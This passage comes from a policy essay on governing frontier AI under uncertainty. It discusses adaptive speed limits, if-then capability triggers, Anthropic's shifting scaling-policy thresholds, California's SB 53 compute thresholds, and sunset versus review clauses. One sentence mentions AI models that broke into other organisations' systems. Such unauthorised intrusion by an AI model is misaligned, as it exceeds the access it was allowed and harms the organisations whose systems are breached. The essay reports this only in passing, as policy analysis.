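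The biggest omission is the choice of acting next year. Suppose a government would know for certain by then whether it wanted restraint. Acting now gives it an option worth 6 on average (0.2 × 0.3 × 100) at a cost of 1, a net gain of 5. If it waits, it bears that cost only in the one case in five where it wants restraint. Its net gain in that case is 29, or 5.8 averaged over all cases, if the option is still available. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of losing the option during the year is below about 14%. A government will rarely learn this much in a year, and the less it learns, the lower that threshold becomes.

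### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

A government could also let AI advance at a limited pace and change the pace as it learns. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) works out when this is the best policy. In its model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and can never scale it back down. Nobody knows whether the technology is good or bad for society. The further the firm scales it up, the more society gains if the technology is good, or loses if it is bad.

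People learn about the technology in two ways. *Learning by doing* means scaling it up and watching what happens, which risks spreading something harmful permanently. *Learning by waiting* means letting time pass without scaling it up further, which delays any benefits. Discovering some facts may require both, such as a side effect that appears only after many people have used a product for years.

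The firm favors the technology more than society does because it captures extra gains or escapes some of the harm. For example, suppose the next step would bring society either a gain of 10 or a loss of 10. Society should want the step only if the technology is more than 50% likely to be good. If the firm gets the full gain but bears a loss of only 4, it will want to go ahead whenever that likelihood is above about 29%.

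The regulator's solution is an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go further. The firm pays no tax below this cap. The cap can rise quickly after good news and stay where it is after bad news.

The regulator does not know what the firm has learned or how much the firm stands to gain, so Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each policy by its worst result across all the possibilities. No policy can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by running the technology itself, since the firm may know nothing extra. The speed limit guarantees at least that much. If the firm goes up to the limit, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stops short, it has usually seen news bad enough to deter even a firm that ignores much of the harm, so society would want to stop too. The firm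 might also hold back to keep its options open, and most of the proof goes into showing that this does not hurt society either.

A tax has no such guarantee, because a tax that stops one firm may be too low to stop another with more to gain. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only policy that both has this guarantee and leaves the regulator with no reason to replace it later. The proof assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same, so a newly elected government with different aims could still abolish the limit.

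The result depends on several other assumptions:

- The firm is less cautious than society. A firm that feared lawsuits might abandon something useful, and a cap cannot make it continue.
- The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. This is usually plausible for AI companies, but an intelligence agency may know things about attackers that they don't.
- The regulator can enforce the cap.
- Nobody can reverse the technology. That is true of published weights, but the Commerce Department took Fable away from the public in June 2026.

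The model also has only one firm, so it can't be used to assess David Sacks's worry about China. A cap on American companies might slow AI much less than the model implies if a rival were free to go faster.

Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the speed limit should be or who should set it. They think the 2023 letter calling for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful models taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They wrote this in early June 2026, before AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. But a speed limit need not slow anyone down at first, so a government could set one up and still agree that the letter was premature.

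According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, make companies "specify" and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also limit the inputs to frontier model development and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check than limits on capabilities. The draft's wording has companies specify the bounds, whereas in the model the regulator sets the cap. Unless officials can reject a company's figure, the bound may only describe what the company already planned to do.

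Slowing AI adoption also delays its benefits. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models how quickly an economy adopts AI and how well it can absorb the displacement. In the model, some slower pace is better than instant adoption only if the technology's gains are below a certain level. Above that level, the benefits lost to delay outweigh the savings from an easier adjustment, however the government chooses the pace. People who expect enormous benefits from AI therefore have a consistent reason to oppose slowing its adoption, but that reason is based on jobs and output and doesn't apply to an irreparable catastrophe.

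### Rules that take effect at a measured capability

Legislators who disagree about where AI is heading can still agree on what to do if a model reaches a particular ability. Companies call a promise of this kind an *if-then commitment*. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if a model can meaningfully help novices to make and use weapons of mass destruction, then its developer adds security, restricts its use and monitors it in real time. The safeguards apply sooner if AI advances faster than expected, and never apply if it stalls before then. Legislators therefore don't have to predict when a model will reach the ability, but someone still has to pay for tests and safeguards in advance.

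Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023 and that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy set capability thresholds and the safeguards each one required, and Anthropic was to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or already had the stricter safeguards.

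The policy had some effect. Anthropic's review of it (2026) credits it with pushing the company to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which the company switched on in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but the filters exist and the date is public.

However, the tests did not keep up with the models. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and its results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish.

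One remedy is to set the trigger well below the dangerous level. If an ability doubles every seven months and a proper study takes fourteen, the study has to start by the time models reach a quarter of the dangerous level. Anthropic once mentioned a sixfold safety margin, but dropped it in October 2024 because the science of testing could not support a precise figure. At the same time, it extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that frequent testing had left its staff too little time to improve the tests.

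A rule can also set what happens when the tests are inconclusive. The developer could still release the model if regulators had to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer had to show that it was safe enough. Anthropic made the cautious choice and added its safeguards when it could not rule out the danger, but it found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

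### When companies move their own thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July lists changes since 2023. The threshold for AI that automates AI research has changed the most.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two thresholds: AI that fully automates entry-level research work, and AI that dramatically speeds up scaling |
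| February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| July 2026 | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation |

Doubling the rate of progress is a very high bar. Anthropic explains that if models normally improved by a factor of 9 in a year, from computing power and better methods combined, they would have to improve by a factor of about 81 to meet the test. It also decided in July that steady progress would not meet the test, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. For example, if research was getting twice as hard and AI made researchers twice as productive, the rate would not change.

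This makes sense because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate is not runaway. The company also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Thresholds written in 2023 were partly guesses, and a company that never revised them would be ignoring what it had learned. But the company that revises the threshold also bears the consequences of crossing it. Williams and Freund point out that a threshold that triggers expensive safeguards or a pause gives a company a reason not to declare that it has reached it.

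In February 2026 Anthropic also weakened its commitments for when a model crosses a threshold. It dropped the implied promise to pause, arguing that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. This repeats the argument from competition, now in a safety policy. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Neither promise applies if the race is close and some competitors are careless, which is also when pausing would be hardest. The company says it would strongly consider pausing anyway.

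Williams and Freund note that an escape clause in a footnote had already made the old promise conditional. They were at first rather negative about the change but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. Their view is reasonable as a judgement of the company, but for a legislator the change is good evidence that voluntary triggers get weaker as they become harder to keep. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises another company's framework for making the risk it will accept depend on what other companies do.

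If a law applied the same trigger to every company, none could use domestic competitors as an excuse, but the trigger would still be hard to measure. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (October 2026) described a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Those numbers are harder to redefine than "dramatic acceleration". But testing a model can't show how many deaths it would cause, so officials would have to predict how people would use it, the kind of forecast that triggers were meant to avoid.

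### What California's law requires

California's SB 53 lets large AI developers set their own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but requires them to describe those thresholds in a published safety framework. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that developers must also comply with their frameworks and review them every year. If a developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

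The law therefore makes it harder for a company to move a threshold quietly, but a company about to cross one could still raise it, explain why, and comply with the law. Anthropic has a separate document for meeting its legal duties, so its changes to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not necessarily alter what California can enforce.

California's law uses computing power to decide which models it covers. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* reports that the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the European Union presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A developer can count operations before training ends,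 without a laboratory trial.

But the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. At the fastest, it would need about 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year, which is below both thresholds. California's law would probably still cover each year's largest models, but it would miss later models that matched their ability with fewer operations.

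### Review dates and expiry dates

Legislators expected SB 53's definitions to go out of date. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The department must consult academics and industry and consider federal and international thresholds, among other things.

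An earlier version of the bill let the state's attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered. An analysis for the California Assembly lists removing that power among several changes made to answer opponents. The legislature now gets a yearly report instead, and the definitions change only if it passes another law. The opponents had a fair point, since an official with that power could extend the law to companies that legislators never meant to cover. But a yearly report is a weak remedy for a threshold that loses at least two-thirds of its meaning in a year.

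An expiry date, or *sunset clause*, has the opposite default. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft would also have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

| Clause | Example | If legislators do nothing |
|---|---|---|
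| Review | SB 53's definitions | The old definitions stay |
| Expiry | The three-year override of state laws | States get their powers back |
| Power to update | The power removed from SB 53 | An official can still change the rule |

A rule with a review clause stays in force unless people who want to change it win a majority, while a rule with an expiry date ends unless people who want to keep it win one. Supporters of California's ban on face recognition in police body cameras needed a majority to keep it, and the ban lapsed. An expiry date can also favour regulation when the expiring rule limits what states may do, as the override in the federal draft does.

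Funding can expire too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement binds companies only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. If Congress required tests but let the centre's funding lapse, the requirement would remain law but have little effect.

Expiry dates suit rules against harms that people can repair, such as job losses, because legislators can limit the damage by passing the rule again if it lapses by mistake. Expiry dates are much less suitable for chip tracking and other measures that preserve an option. A chip-tracking law that expired in September 2025 would have come up for renewal while many people thought AI was slowing down. Congress might have renewed it after Mythos, but by then companies would have had seven months to sell untracked chips.

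For those measures, a review that can update the rules is probably better, provided the law limits that power. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors say their bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They also promise due process for companies, which matters more if officials can tighten a rule without a new vote.
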